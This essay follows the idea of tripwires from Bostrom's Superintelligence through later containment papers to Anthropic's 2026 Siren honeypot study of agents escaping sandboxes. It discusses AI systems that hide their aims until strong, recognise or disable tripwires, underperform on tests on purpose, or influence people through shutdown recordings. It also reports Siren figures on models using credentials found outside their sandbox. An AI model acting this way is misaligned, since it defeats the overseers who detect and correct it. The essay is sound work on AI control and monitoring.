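# Tripwires in Bostrom's Superintelligence and the honeypots, monitors and audits of later AI control

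## The control problem and the idea of detecting a dangerous AI system

In AI safety, a tripwire is a test of an AI system, possibly hidden from that system, that triggers a shutdown if it finds signs of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book about the possible consequences of building machines far more capable than people. Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical machine, but AI companies now have real systems to watch, and they use different methods to catch dangerous behaviour. They repeat staged tests many times, run monitors whose error rates can be measured, and have people review only part of what the monitors flag. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general approach defence-in-depth. Developers combine safeguards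 across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

### The control problem

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of ensuring that an AI system serves its developers' wishes, even if it becomes more capable than they are.

Bostrom bases the control problem on a standard idea in economics, in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf. John Danaher, an academic who wrote a series of blog posts on the book in 2014, gives an example in a post that appeared with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A buyer with no time to look at houses hires someone to view them and negotiate the price. Their interests differ, because the agent wants the fee and will never have to live in the house. The agent also knows things the buyer has no way of knowing,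 such as how many houses the agent really visited.

An AI project contains two relationships of this kind. The first is between the sponsor and the engineers, who might be disloyal. Bostrom thinks ordinary management can deal with this through background checks, version control for the software, and close oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. He adds that these measures take money and time, so a project in a tight race may skimp on them. The second relationship is between the engineers and the system they are building. Bostrom thinks this one requires new techniques, and he reserves the term "control problem" for it. He proposed the monitors and auditors in 2014 as a safeguard against disloyal staff, whereas much of the later practice uses them to check the AI system.

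Timing makes the second problem harder. Bostrom argues that developers must have a method of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop or correct it. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a later post in the series, Danaher says that, strictly, the control problem faces the people building the precursor to a superintelligence.

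### Why good behaviour may not settle the matter

Engineers test most new technologies in the laboratory, then in a small field trial, and then release them gradually, stopping if something goes wrong. Good early results are a fair guide to how a device will behave later, because the device has no goals that the results could affect.

Bostrom thinks developers can't infer that a system is safe from its good behavior in testing if the system can plan. In the scenario he calls the treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. If a system understands its own position and has aims its developers would reject, it has a reason to cooperate during testing, because cooperating gets it released. A system with good aims cooperates too, so the developers see the same test results in both cases.

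A system can also become dangerous without initially deceiving anyone. Bostrom imagines developers giving a system the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only in ordinary ways, such as giving helpful answers and earning money, and everyone is more pleased as it improves. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. A test for hidden plans would have found nothing before then, because there was no hidden plan yet. The goal was faulty from the start, but the fault didn't affect the system's behaviour until it had more options.

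Some readers of the book did not find this frightening. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on it in 2014, cites two of them in *Superintelligence 13*, her notes on the chapter about control. Brian Clegg, whose review of the book was mostly favourable, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly treated control as an engineering matter and expected people to change an AI system's algorithms if they disliked its decisions. He thought engineers were very unlikely to build a system nobody could alter, and that a system reprogramming itself on its own was the least likely of the scenarios he considered.

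These arguments are reasonable for a system whose misbehaviour shows early. Shutting down Clegg's power station helps only if somebody decides to do it in time, and Kelly's engineers can correct only the decisions they have noticed and can still reverse. In the treacherous turn, people notice the danger too late. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether signs of danger would appear while people could still act on them, and whether anybody would be looking in the right place.

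Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is, meaning that an AI system operates beyond anyone's power to rein it in. Some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to worry about, according to a summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They remain divided even in a year when AI agents from OpenAI reached the internet and attacked another company. In the summary, a system is "misaligned", a term used throughout the later literature, if its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

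### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the outcomes it pursues.

Motivation selection seems the more complete answer, since a system that wanted the right things would need little guarding. Grace's notes for the following week, *Superintelligence 14*, describe Bostrom's versions of it. Developers might write the right values down directly, as Isaac Asimov did in fiction with his laws of robotics. They might give the system goals so modest that it has little interest in the wider world, or specify a procedure for working out what people value and have the machine carry it out. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already decent and make it smarter. Developers would still need to check whether any of these methods had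 worked, and the treacherous turn is a reason to distrust the most natural check, which is to watch how the system behaves.

Capability control comes in four kinds:

- **Boxing** confines the system, physically or by restricting the flow of information, so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen channels.
- **Incentives** arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating with its developers serves its own goals.
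- **Stunting** holds back the system's abilities, for instance with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data.
- **Tripwires** detect an attempted transgression or another sign of danger and react automatically, by shutting the system down.

Boxing and stunting can work even if developers never detect anything. If the containment holds, the goals of the system inside don't matter. A tripwire is useless unless it detects something. Incentives also depend on detection, though less obviously, because a penalty deters only if the system expects its developers to notice what it did.

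Bostrom attaches numbers to this expectation. In one of his incentive schemes, the system values secret strings of digits, called cryptographic reward tokens, which its developers hand out one at a time. The first token provides 99% of all the utility (value, as the system itself judges it) that the system could ever obtain, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the system believes that working against its developers carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps that risk below 1%. Rebelling then lowers its chance of getting that token by at least one percentage point. For the first token, this is an expected loss of at least 0.99% of its maximum utility. All the later tokens together are worth only 1%, and a cooperative system can already expect to collect nearly all of that, so a system that maximises its utility cooperates.

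With these illustrative numbers, the system only has to believe that the developers would catch and punish about one in fifty acts of defiance. Danaher's IEET post lists Bostrom's reasons for doubting the scheme, including that the system might not trust the humans who hold the tokens to keep rewarding it, and that those humans might be unable to judge the quality of its work. Still, Bostrom had already stated a chance of detection as a percentage in the 2014 book.

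The usual complaint about capability control is that it makes a system less useful. Bostrom points out that a completely isolated system would have no effect on the world, so there would be little point in having one. Grace adds in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful group could meanwhile build an unconstrained one. But she wonders whether this is too pessimistic. People might get nearly as much use from a constrained system as from one that shared their goals, if they dealt with it in the right way, or it might at least help them reach a safer position. She mentions that she and the researcher Paul Christiano had both written about getting useful work out of agents that are working against you.

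AI control, a later research programme, studies how developers can safely use a model even if it is working against them. The term has had this meaning since a 2023 proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines a system as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned. Developers can therefore assess control by measuring what damage a model can do without being stopped, and they don't have to determine its goals first.

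Bostrom classes detecting a dangerous AI system as a form of capability control. Developers now hope to keep using the system while they monitor it, so they need to know how well the monitoring works.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A smoke detector can stay silent during a fire, which is a miss, or go off because someone made toast, which is a false alarm. Including the two correct outcomes, there are four possibilities.

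| | The alarm sounds | The alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a fire** | hit | miss |
| **There is no fire** | false alarm | correct silence |

Each error has its own rate. Suppose a manufacturer lights 10 test fires and the detector sounds for 9 of them. Its hit rate is 90%, and its miss rate is 10%. If the same detector sounds during 4 of 200 ordinary dinners, its false-alarm rate is 2%. The hit rate is a share of fires and the false-alarm rate is a share of harmless dinners, so neither can be worked out from the other. A buyer needs both to judge a detector, because one that sounds constantly has a perfect hit rate and one with no battery never raises a false alarm.

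The same definitions apply to AI systems. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. For a detector of a given quality, the two tend to rise together, because making it more sensitive leads it to flag more actions of both kinds.

How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on what the alarm sets off. If a smoke detector only beeps, the cook can ignore a false alarm and carry on. If it floods the kitchen, the household will want it much less sensitive, even at a somewhat greater risk of missing a fire. If it demolished the house, it would have to be right almost every time it went off. Shutting down an AI project for good is much closer to demolishing the house, while asking a person to look at one odd action is closer to beeping.

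In one respect, a burglar alarm is a closer comparison than a smoke detector, because some burglars know how alarms work. A manufacturer can test a smoke detector with staged fires and expect the same hit rate in a bedroom, since smoke behaves the same way in both places. An AI system that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. If it does, the hit rate on staged cases is weak evidence of how many real cases would be caught.

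Developers now also look for danger using honeypots, monitors and audits. A honeypot is a staged opportunity for a system to misbehave, set up so that taking it does no harm and leaves a record. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that examines a system's actions or reasoning and flags what looks dangerous. In an audit, reviewers whom the developers have reason to trust look more closely at as many of those actions or flags as they have time for.

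Honeypots already appear in Bostrom's book, as bait to place beside a tripwire. He was thinking of an alarm that ends a project when it goes off. Developers today have several kinds of detectors, whose hit rates and false-alarm rates they can try to estimate, and most alarms lead to a second look. What changes when developers replace a single project-ending alarm with several detectors whose error rates they estimate?

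## Bostrom's tripwire and what it assumes

Bostrom describes tripwires in little more than a page of *Superintelligence*, starting on page 137. A tripwire runs diagnostic tests on the system, "possibly without its knowledge". After a shutdown, the programmers can review recordings of the suspicious activity and change the system's code or surroundings before restarting it. If the problem is fundamental, they might abandon the project.

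The alarm therefore stops the machine, and people decide afterwards what happens to the project. Danaher's summary for the IEET is more drastic: crossing a tripwire gets the whole project shut down and destroyed. Bostrom's book treats that as a last resort and allows for much milder responses. For one kind of tripwire, he suggests only slowing the system down or pausing it. After an ordinary trip, the developers lose some time and have to restart, so they can tolerate a few false alarms.

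Bostrom also thinks designers should write down how they expect the system to function and then surround it with many tripwires that go off if it violates any of those expectations. Such a tripwire is useful even when nothing terrible was about to happen, because the designers learn early that they have misunderstood the system. Bostrom gives no figure for how often a tripwire would miss a dangerous system or stop a harmless one.

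### What sets a tripwire off

Bostrom sorts tripwires into three kinds, according to whether they monitor a system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking.

Behaviour tripwires are meant to detect attempts to break out. Bostrom imagines detectors around a boxed system that might pick up an attempt to send radio signals or to use parts of the computer that are off limits. One of his examples is the "Ethernet port of Eden", a socket that looks like an internet connection but leads to a shutdown switch.

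Ability tripwires measure what the system can do. Automated tests run frequently, and an alarm goes off if the system is improving unexpectedly fast or has come close to a level of skill that the developers consider dangerous. It helps to have both conditions. If the alarm responded only to gains of more than 10% in a week, a system that improved by 5% every week would never set it off, even though its score after a year would be more than twelve times what it was. Stopping this system would require a limit on the level of skill, and the developers would have to set that limit in the right place.

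Content tripwires monitor what happens inside the system. Any change in how it represents its final values (the things it pursues for their own sake) might trigger an automatic shutdown and a review. Developers could also look for odd patterns in its use of computing resources. More ambitiously, they could read its beliefs, plans and justifications as it forms them, and search for the moment when it first decides to conceal its intentions, since it may be good at hiding them afterwards.

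All of this requires that developers can read the system's thoughts. Bostrom points out that some neural networks store information in a way that doesn't match human concepts, which he thinks may be a reason to avoid building such systems. Developers built them anyway, and today's leading AI systems are large neural networks.

Behaviour tripwires have a different weakness, which is that a system may never get the chance to attempt what they are meant to detect. On a computer with no internet connection, a system that wants one looks the same as a system that doesn't care. Bostrom therefore suggests adding honeypots (a term from computer security), such as the fake port. If the developers have designed a system not to want internet access, they can install the port and see whether the system tries to use it.

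### Why Bostrom relied on it mainly during development

Bostrom calls tripwires important, but only as an addition to other methods and mainly while a system is under development. He says that, like stunting, they can serve as a temporary safeguard. Developers could in principle keep using tripwires once the system is in operation, particularly if it stays in its box. But he very much doubts that tripwires could restrain a full superintelligence, because it would be hard for people to be sure that such a system could not get around a device they had invented.

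During development the system is weaker than it will be later, so it is less likely to get around the tripwires. Other methods also make tripwires more effective. A box sets a boundary, and a behaviour tripwire detects attempts to cross it. Limited hardware can slow how fast the system's abilities grow, which gives the developers time to test it at several levels below its full strength.

A behaviour tripwire can be useful despite the risk of a treacherous turn, even though it is also a test of how a system behaves. Unlike in an ordinary safety trial, developers only have to draw a conclusion when the system behaves badly. A scheming system has an obvious reason to fake good behaviour but seldom has a reason to fake bad behaviour, so developers can learn a great deal from an alarm even if they learn little when none goes off.

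Bostrom's other reservation is about the people in charge. A tripwire that works as intended still adds no safety if programmers or managers, impatient to make progress, switch the system back on unchanged or after a token change that keeps the tripwire from going off on the next run. The token change seems worse to me, since the fault is still there and the tripwire no longer responds to it. Danaher describes developers who lose patience because tripwires keep interrupting them, but in Bostrom's account a single interruption is enough.

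### Five assumptions

A hypothetical company keeps an AI system on isolated computers and has it design batteries. The engineers have installed a fake internet port, test the system's programming skill every Monday, and run a program that checks whether its stored goals have changed. Without their knowledge, the system has acquired an aim they would reject and could pursue better with access to the outside world. On Tuesday night it tries the port, which triggers a switch that cuts the power. The engineers read the recordings on Wednesday and leave the system off until they have found and repaired the fault.

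This is a tripwire working as Bostrom intended. He doesn't list the assumptions behind it, but there are at least five.

A tripwire works only if the danger shows some sign before it does harm. Suppose the battery system isn't trying to leave its box. Its goal is to maximise a score for battery capacity, and the designs with the best scores sometimes catch fire. It breaks no rule and touches no port. The engineers approve a design, and the first sign of danger is a fire in a customer's garage. Bostrom's example of the electrodes is similar. An ability tripwire offers some protection here, since it responds to what a system could do, not to what it is trying to do.

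A detector also has to pick up the sign, and designers install detectors only for the violations they have imagined. The battery engineers are guarding a port, but the system might instead write a design report that urges one of them to connect it to the internet, and no detector is examining the reports. Bostrom gives an example of how easily designers overlook something. A machine with no radio transmitter might still send radio signals by moving the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns. Enclosing the machine in a metal mesh solves the problem, but somebody has to think of it first, and he wonders how many similar weaknesses nobody has noticed.

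In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, a participant in Grace's reading group proposed a way to rely less on either of these assumptions. Programmers would make a system halt as soon as it was 99.95% sure that it had improved on its objective by at least 1%, then inspect the result before letting it continue. The system would stop whether or not anything looked wrong, so nobody would need to specify the signs of danger in advance. This would limit the damage between inspections, provided the first 1% improvement was harmless. Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt that in the book. A system that only has to find a plan with a high enough probability of success may settle on one that people would consider absurd or catastrophic.

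The system must also be unable to recognise the detector or disable it. If the battery system works out that an internet port on an isolated computer is probably a trap, it will leave the port alone, and the engineers will get the same record as from a harmless system. If it can rewrite the program that checks its goals, the record will also look clean. How much secrecy matters depends on the tripwire. Bait stops working once the system recognises it. A skills test can be open, although a system that knows how the developers will use the results might do badly on purpose. A program that reads the system's goals needs no secrecy, as long as the system can't alter the program or its input.

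Shutdown has to work in time. The fake port triggers the switch directly, so on Tuesday night there is hardly any delay. The skills test is much slower. If the system's ability jumps at a random moment during the week, the engineers find out three and a half days later on average, and up to a week later at worst. Cutting the power also stops only what is running on those computers, not the production of a design that the company has already sent to a factory.

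In his discussion of boxing, Bostrom raises the possibility that a system that expects people to examine its remains after a shutdown could break down in whatever way makes them most likely to switch it on again. The recordings that programmers study after an alarm would then be another way for the system to influence them.

Finally, people have to respect the result. Suppose the battery company is due to launch its product in two weeks. The engineers tell themselves that the system tried the port by accident, so they remove the port and restart. Even reasonably careful engineers could do this, because they will have come to expect an innocent explanation after earlier false alarms. If the company has 20 tripwires, and each has an independent 1% chance of going off falsely in a given week, the chance of at least one false stop that week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is roughly one week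 in every five or six. The company can add more tripwires to cover more kinds of danger, but the extra false alarms will give the engineers even more reason to ignore them. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, warn that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to produce false positives, with disastrous results.

A tripwire stops a danger only if all five assumptions hold, so one weak assumption can ruin an otherwise good tripwire. To use invented numbers, suppose each assumption has a 90% chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that the tripwire works is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making one assumption certain raises this only to 66%. But if the system recognises the trap nine times out of ten, the chance falls to less than 7%, even with the other four assumptions still at 90%.

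Extra tripwires help if they fail for different reasons. If a system has learned to leave ports alone, twenty fake ports are not much better than one.

### Keeping a tripwire hidden and intact

Much of the early writing on tripwires is about the risk that a system will recognise or disable them. Bostrom had worked on this problem before he wrote *Superintelligence*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong covers the same methods more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. One group of methods, which he calls checks and balances, aims to catch an oracle in the early stages of dangerous behaviour so that people can presumably terminate it. This is very close to Bostrom's later definition of a tripwire.

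The most promising of these checks doesn't need to be secret. The developers ask the oracle only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time. After it has answered, they choose some answers at random and check them exhaustively. Armstrong insists on this order because the oracle may answer a question differently if it can work out in advance that the question is a test. If the developers choose afterwards, it can't tell which answers they will check.

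Armstrong thinks that checking about a thousand answers would give a pretty good estimate of an oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions the developers asked. This is clearly right if the oracle lies often. If one answer in a hundred is false, a thousand random checks have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of missing every false answer. But if only one answer in ten thousand is false, the same number of checks will miss them all about 90% of the time. An oracle that lies only on the few questions where lies matter most would probably pass. Random checks give a good estimate of how often the oracle lies, but a single lie may be enough to cause a disaster.

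The restriction to questions that people could answer themselves is also serious, since an oracle is useful mainly because it might answer questions they can't. When the developers don't know the truth, Armstrong suggests asking several different oracles the same question and preventing them from communicating. A lie would then succeed only if they all happened to tell the same one. He thinks this is unlikely if the oracles are quite different, especially if they have different motivations and don't know one another's.

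Armstrong is less convinced by honeypots. He thinks they are important early on for testing whether an oracle will betray its developers, but almost useless once it is superintelligent. He compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which is a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve are less clever than God. Bostrom makes the same allusion with his "Ethernet port of Eden", two years after the longer paper.

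Armstrong and Bostrom differ on whether the system should know about the checks. Armstrong counts it as a benefit that the risk of getting caught would push an oracle to behave well. In the book, Bostrom separates tripwires from incentives because a tripwire does not rely on the system knowing what will happen if it does something forbidden. A secret tripwire can catch a system but can't deter it, while a system that knows exactly where a tripwire is can avoid it. Developers might get some of both benefits by telling the system that there are tripwires but not where they are, which is much the same way random checks work.

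In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed tripwires for much more ordinary systems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that might arise from machine learning. The paragraph on "trip wires" is part of their discussion of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Amodei and colleagues suggest deliberately leaving in some plausible weaknesses that the system could exploit but wouldn't if its goals were right. The developers monitor these weaknesses, and if the system exploits one, they receive an alert and the system stops immediately.

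This combines Bostrom's tripwire with his bait, but the aim is more modest. Amodei and his co-authors say that trip wires would not solve reward hacking, though they might reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. They accept that a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trap, avoid it, and do harm in some less obvious way. Most importantly, developers could try this on systems they already had, such as a program that cheats at a video game, which is much easier to study than a hypothetical superintelligence.

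Even a tripwire that the system hasn't noticed has to stay intact to work. Babcock and colleagues start from the theory that an advanced AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Such a system might try to bypass or remove its tripwires, and they concede that tripwires would be ineffective if it had full control over its own hardware. But they argue that developers can build security boundaries inside the containment system and separate the AI system from the tripwires, so that it could neither disable them nor learn their details.

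They divide tripwires into two types by what their designer needs to understand. A semantic tripwire monitors the contents of a system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, so its designer needs detailed knowledge of how the system thinks. A technical tripwire monitors features of the system's operation that don't depend on the algorithm, such as whether it has modified itself or whether code is running somewhere it shouldn't be.

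Bostrom classes both scanning a system's plans and measuring its use of computing resources as content monitoring, but only the scan is semantic in this sense. Babcock and his co-authors compare a semantic tripwire to an assert statement, a line of code that states something that should be true at that point and typically halts the program if it isn't. Unlike an assert statement, a semantic tripwire should be hidden from the program that contains it, ideally in memory that the AI system cannot read. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design the contents of such tripwires, because nobody had yet invented most of the algorithms that advanced systems would use. They advised researchers to work on technical tripwires first.

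Companies already used one type of technical tripwire, the intrusion detection system, to notice when someone had broken into their computers. Babcock and his co-authors wanted to combine these systems with several different layers of containment. They argued that detection makes the layers more valuable because a failed attempt to get past them then has bad consequences for the AI.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of getting through a barrier each time it tries. If nobody notices its failures, it can keep trying, and it has a 95% chance of getting through within 300 attempts. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown. On any one attempt, the system gets through 1% of the time, gets caught 49.5% of the time, and otherwise tries again, so its chance of ever getting through is 1 in 50.5, or about 2%. Even a detector that misses half of all failed attempts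 removes nearly all of the risk in this example. But the calculation assumes that the developers don't just restart the system after an alarm, which would let it try again.

Babcock and colleagues found that every major product for isolating software had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would hold against an intelligence greater than ours. Disconnecting the computers from the internet would still leave the monitoring equipment and the integrity of the tests unprotected. Their reply to the problem of disabled tripwires is sound in principle, but it depends on boundaries that nobody had yet shown how to make reliable. They describe containment as a tool for testing and development, not a long-term solution.

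The case for secrecy has also weakened. Babcock and his co-authors thought that hiding information from a contained system would be easier than keeping ordinary secrets, because researchers control everything it learns from. Companies have since built language models that learn from enormous collections of public text, which may well include discussions of tripwires. Developers can still hide the location of a particular trap from such a model, but they can hardly assume that it has never encountered the idea of a tripwire.

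Two of their smaller suggestions address problems Bostrom left open. They note that research on human factors suggests a tripwire might need to censor the details of what happened. This would offer some protection against a system that uses its own recordings to manipulate people, but it would make the fault harder for programmers to diagnose. They also recommend supervising a system from outside, in real time and with some redundancy, and testing that supervision with varied drills. Drills let developers find out how often their detectors work, which Bostrom's account left entirely to judgement.

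### Later uses of the word

Later writers have used "tripwire" for two different ideas. In AI policy it can mean a capability threshold, as in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model can do something dangerous, such as automate AI research, its developer must delay development or deployment if necessary until certain precautions are in place. This resembles Bostrom's ability tripwire, but it doesn't need to be secret, and nothing happens automatically, so it relies on companies to keep their promises. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose building the tripwire into the system's own goals. They would give a system the single final goal of being shut down, and put obstacles in its way that it could overcome only by using a dangerous ability. For example,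 developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes. Until the system can do that, it works for people in exchange for access to the safe, and if it learns to hack, it uses the skill to switch itself off. Such a system has no reason to avoid the tripwire, because setting it off achieves its goal. But it is difficult to ensure that the system has this goal, since training might instead give it the goal of pressing the button, whether or not shutdown follows. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their proposal doesn't really help with the treacherous turn.

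## Honeypots: from a single trap to a measured rate

Bostrom borrowed the honeypot from computer security, where people had been using bait against intruders since the 1980s. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed that somebody was using them without permission. The intruder rarely stayed connected long enough for anyone to trace the call, so Stoll made up a military research project and filled a directory with official documents about it. As he describes in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), the intruder stayed to read them, and the trace led to Hannover in West Germany. The documents also gave an address for requesting more information, and months later a man in Pittsburgh wrote to it. Since Stoll had invented the project, the man could only have heard of it through somebody who had read the files.

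Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories mostly wanted to watch his intruder. In *An Evening with Berferd* (1992), he describes spending hours pretending to be a badly run computer, making up its replies by hand. He and his colleagues then built a confined environment where the intruder could do no harm, and studied him for months.

Stoll and Cheswick already knew they had an intruder. In the early 2000s Lance Spitzner, who founded the Honeynet Project to study attackers, turned bait into a general method of detecting intruders. He defined a honeypot as a resource whose value lies in its unauthorised use. In one of his examples, a hospital adds a made-up patient called John F. Kennedy to its records. No member of staff has any reason to open the file, so anybody who does is probably snooping.

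Because the bait has no legitimate use, its false-alarm rate is close to zero, with only the occasional mistyped name triggering it by accident. But its hit rate may be poor, since a nurse who looks up only her neighbour's records, for example, will never open the fake file.

### When the bait has an innocent use

Bostrom's fake internet port fits Spitzner's definition because he supposes that the developers designed their system not to want internet access. Such bait is harder to find for AI agents, models that work through a task on their own by running commands and editing files. Stoll's intruder had no legitimate reason to be on the laboratory's computers, whereas an agent's assigned task may give it a good reason to open an unfamiliar file.

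Imagine an electrician who comes to repair the kitchen lights in a flat and can't find the fuse box, so he goes out into the hallway and opens a cupboard. If the cupboard was a trap, he has triggered it, but most people would say he had done nothing wrong. Taking the caretaker's keys, which he finds inside, is more doubtful, although he may only want to get into the meter room. If he then lets himself into a neighbour's flat because her fuse box contains the part he needs, he has clearly gone too far.

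Anyone who sets honeypots for an agent therefore has to score looking at the bait, taking it and misusing it separately. If any contact with the bait counted as misconduct, the false-alarm rate would depend largely on how much searching the task required.

### Siren

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that makes this distinction. Both work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and published their results on 24 November 2026. Agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws that nobody anticipated, and more capable models are better at finding them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Kaviani expects models to keep getting better at this, so that the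 question becomes whether they resist the temptation.

The researchers built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses that were easy to find, so that the results would depend more on a model's tendency to exploit them than on its skill. Inside the sandbox, the model receives a routine system administration task. Something that would help with the task, such as an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service, is outside. Some tasks can't be finished without leaving the sandbox. An outer sandbox with no internet connection surrounds the whole test, so a model that gets out of the inner one can't reach anything real.

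Each scenario also contains text meant to tempt the model, such as a request for a thorough search, a reminder of how much is at stake or a note of urgency. The text never gives permission to leave. Infobae reports that Anthropic used Claude to write and test these texts, and that AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or authorised leaving. The researchers produced more than 1,700 scenarios this way. They tested six Claude models without the safeguards in Anthropic's products to measure how the models themselves behaved.

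They recorded whether a model reached outside (including looking and failed attempts), whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow. Anthropic calls this last outcome misaligned use and worries about it most.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four most recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21–32% of the scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%. Two older models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, misused what they found in 12.7% and 25.8% of scenarios, respectively.

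Misuse does not require scheming. In a typical case, the agent reads a credential from outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, treating this as allowed by its task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security.

Several news reports confused reaching outside the sandbox with misuse. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* says the 5.5 models left the sandbox in 0.6–1.6% of cases, and concludes that the problem has practically disappeared. A Russian article, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), gives the same figures for attempts to get out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement, including the correct 21–32%, but then uses "went rogue" for misuse alone. By contrast, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explicitly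 says that the lower figures are not the rate at which models tried to cross the boundary.

The difference is large enough to change how a developer would use the bait. If Anthropic had treated the bait as a tripwire and shut a model down as soon as it reached outside, it would have stopped the recent models in 21–32% of the scenarios. More than nine in ten of those shutdowns would have ended a run in which no misuse followed, at least in the test as Anthropic ran it. These models still hadn't behaved perfectly, since nobody had told them they could leave. But developers who had to restart a system that often would soon be tempted to disable the tripwire, which is the human failure that worried Bostrom.

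Scoring misuse instead requires judging what counts as reasonable, and this judgement can also be wrong. Suppose a model reaches outside in 30% of scenarios and never misuses anything, but the scorer mistakes 2% of those innocent contacts for misuse. Its measured misuse rate would be 0.6%, the same as the lowest rate in Siren. Scoring errors matter much less for Mythos 5, because a scorer would have to be wrong very often to produce its rate of 25.8%.

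### What a rate makes possible

Anthropic would have learned very little about the difference between these models from a single trap. At the measured rates, Mythos 5 would complete a randomly chosen scenario without misuse about three times in four, and a recent model about 99 times in 100, so usually both would pass. Over 1,700 scenarios, those rates amount to roughly 439 cases of misuse for Mythos 5, 216 for Mythos 5.1 and between 10 and 27 for each of the recent models. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% margin of error on Mythos 5's rate would be about two percentage points, so chance could not explain the gaps between the older models and the recent ones.

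With a rate, developers can also test a remedy by changing one thing and running the scenarios again. Anthropic's simplest remedy was to add a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. According to Infobae, the rules forbid actions such as reading files on the host machine, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to destinations that aren't on the permitted list. If the model needs access it doesn't have, it must stop and tell somebody.

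The models then reached outside 68–96% less often. Clubic puts the rate for the recent models at about 2% or less, which suggests that most of their earlier exploring came from uncertainty about where the boundary was or how seriously to take it, rather than from a settled determination to get out.

Stating the rules also makes the honeypot more like Spitzner's. Once the flat's owner has told the electrician to stay in the kitchen, finding him in the hallway means much more. For the same reason, the result for Mythos 5 is more troubling with the rules than without them. It still reached outside in nearly a quarter of the scenarios, despite explicit instructions to stay in. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in at least roughly three-quarters of the scenarios before Anthropic added them.

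The researchers also varied the temptation. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* describes versions that left out the deadlines and stated costs, the language about searching and permissions, or all of the tempting text. The language about searching widely may have prompted some of the models' attempts to reach outside the sandbox. If so, part of the 21–32% comes from Anthropic's wording of the scenarios, and a company could reduce the problem by wording its search instructions to agents more carefully.

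Another remedy was to give the models a tool for reporting weaknesses to the people who run the sandbox. With this tool, the share of scenarios in which the models reached outside fell by between 7 and 33 percentage points. Anthropic then added a second tool that let a model check whether another model had already reported the same weakness. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of the scenarios. The top of that range is well above the roughly 2% that Anthropic got by stating the rules, but reports also let the developers learn about the flaw and repair it.

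Developers can also use the recorded cases of misuse to calibrate a safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks commands before they run. This classifier is a model that decides whether an action matches what the user asked for. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misuse to it, it blocked the first command directed at the bait in 96–100% of them. The honeypot made this hit rate measurable by supplying examples of real misconduct by a model. A company needs such examples to test a monitor, and it usually has few.

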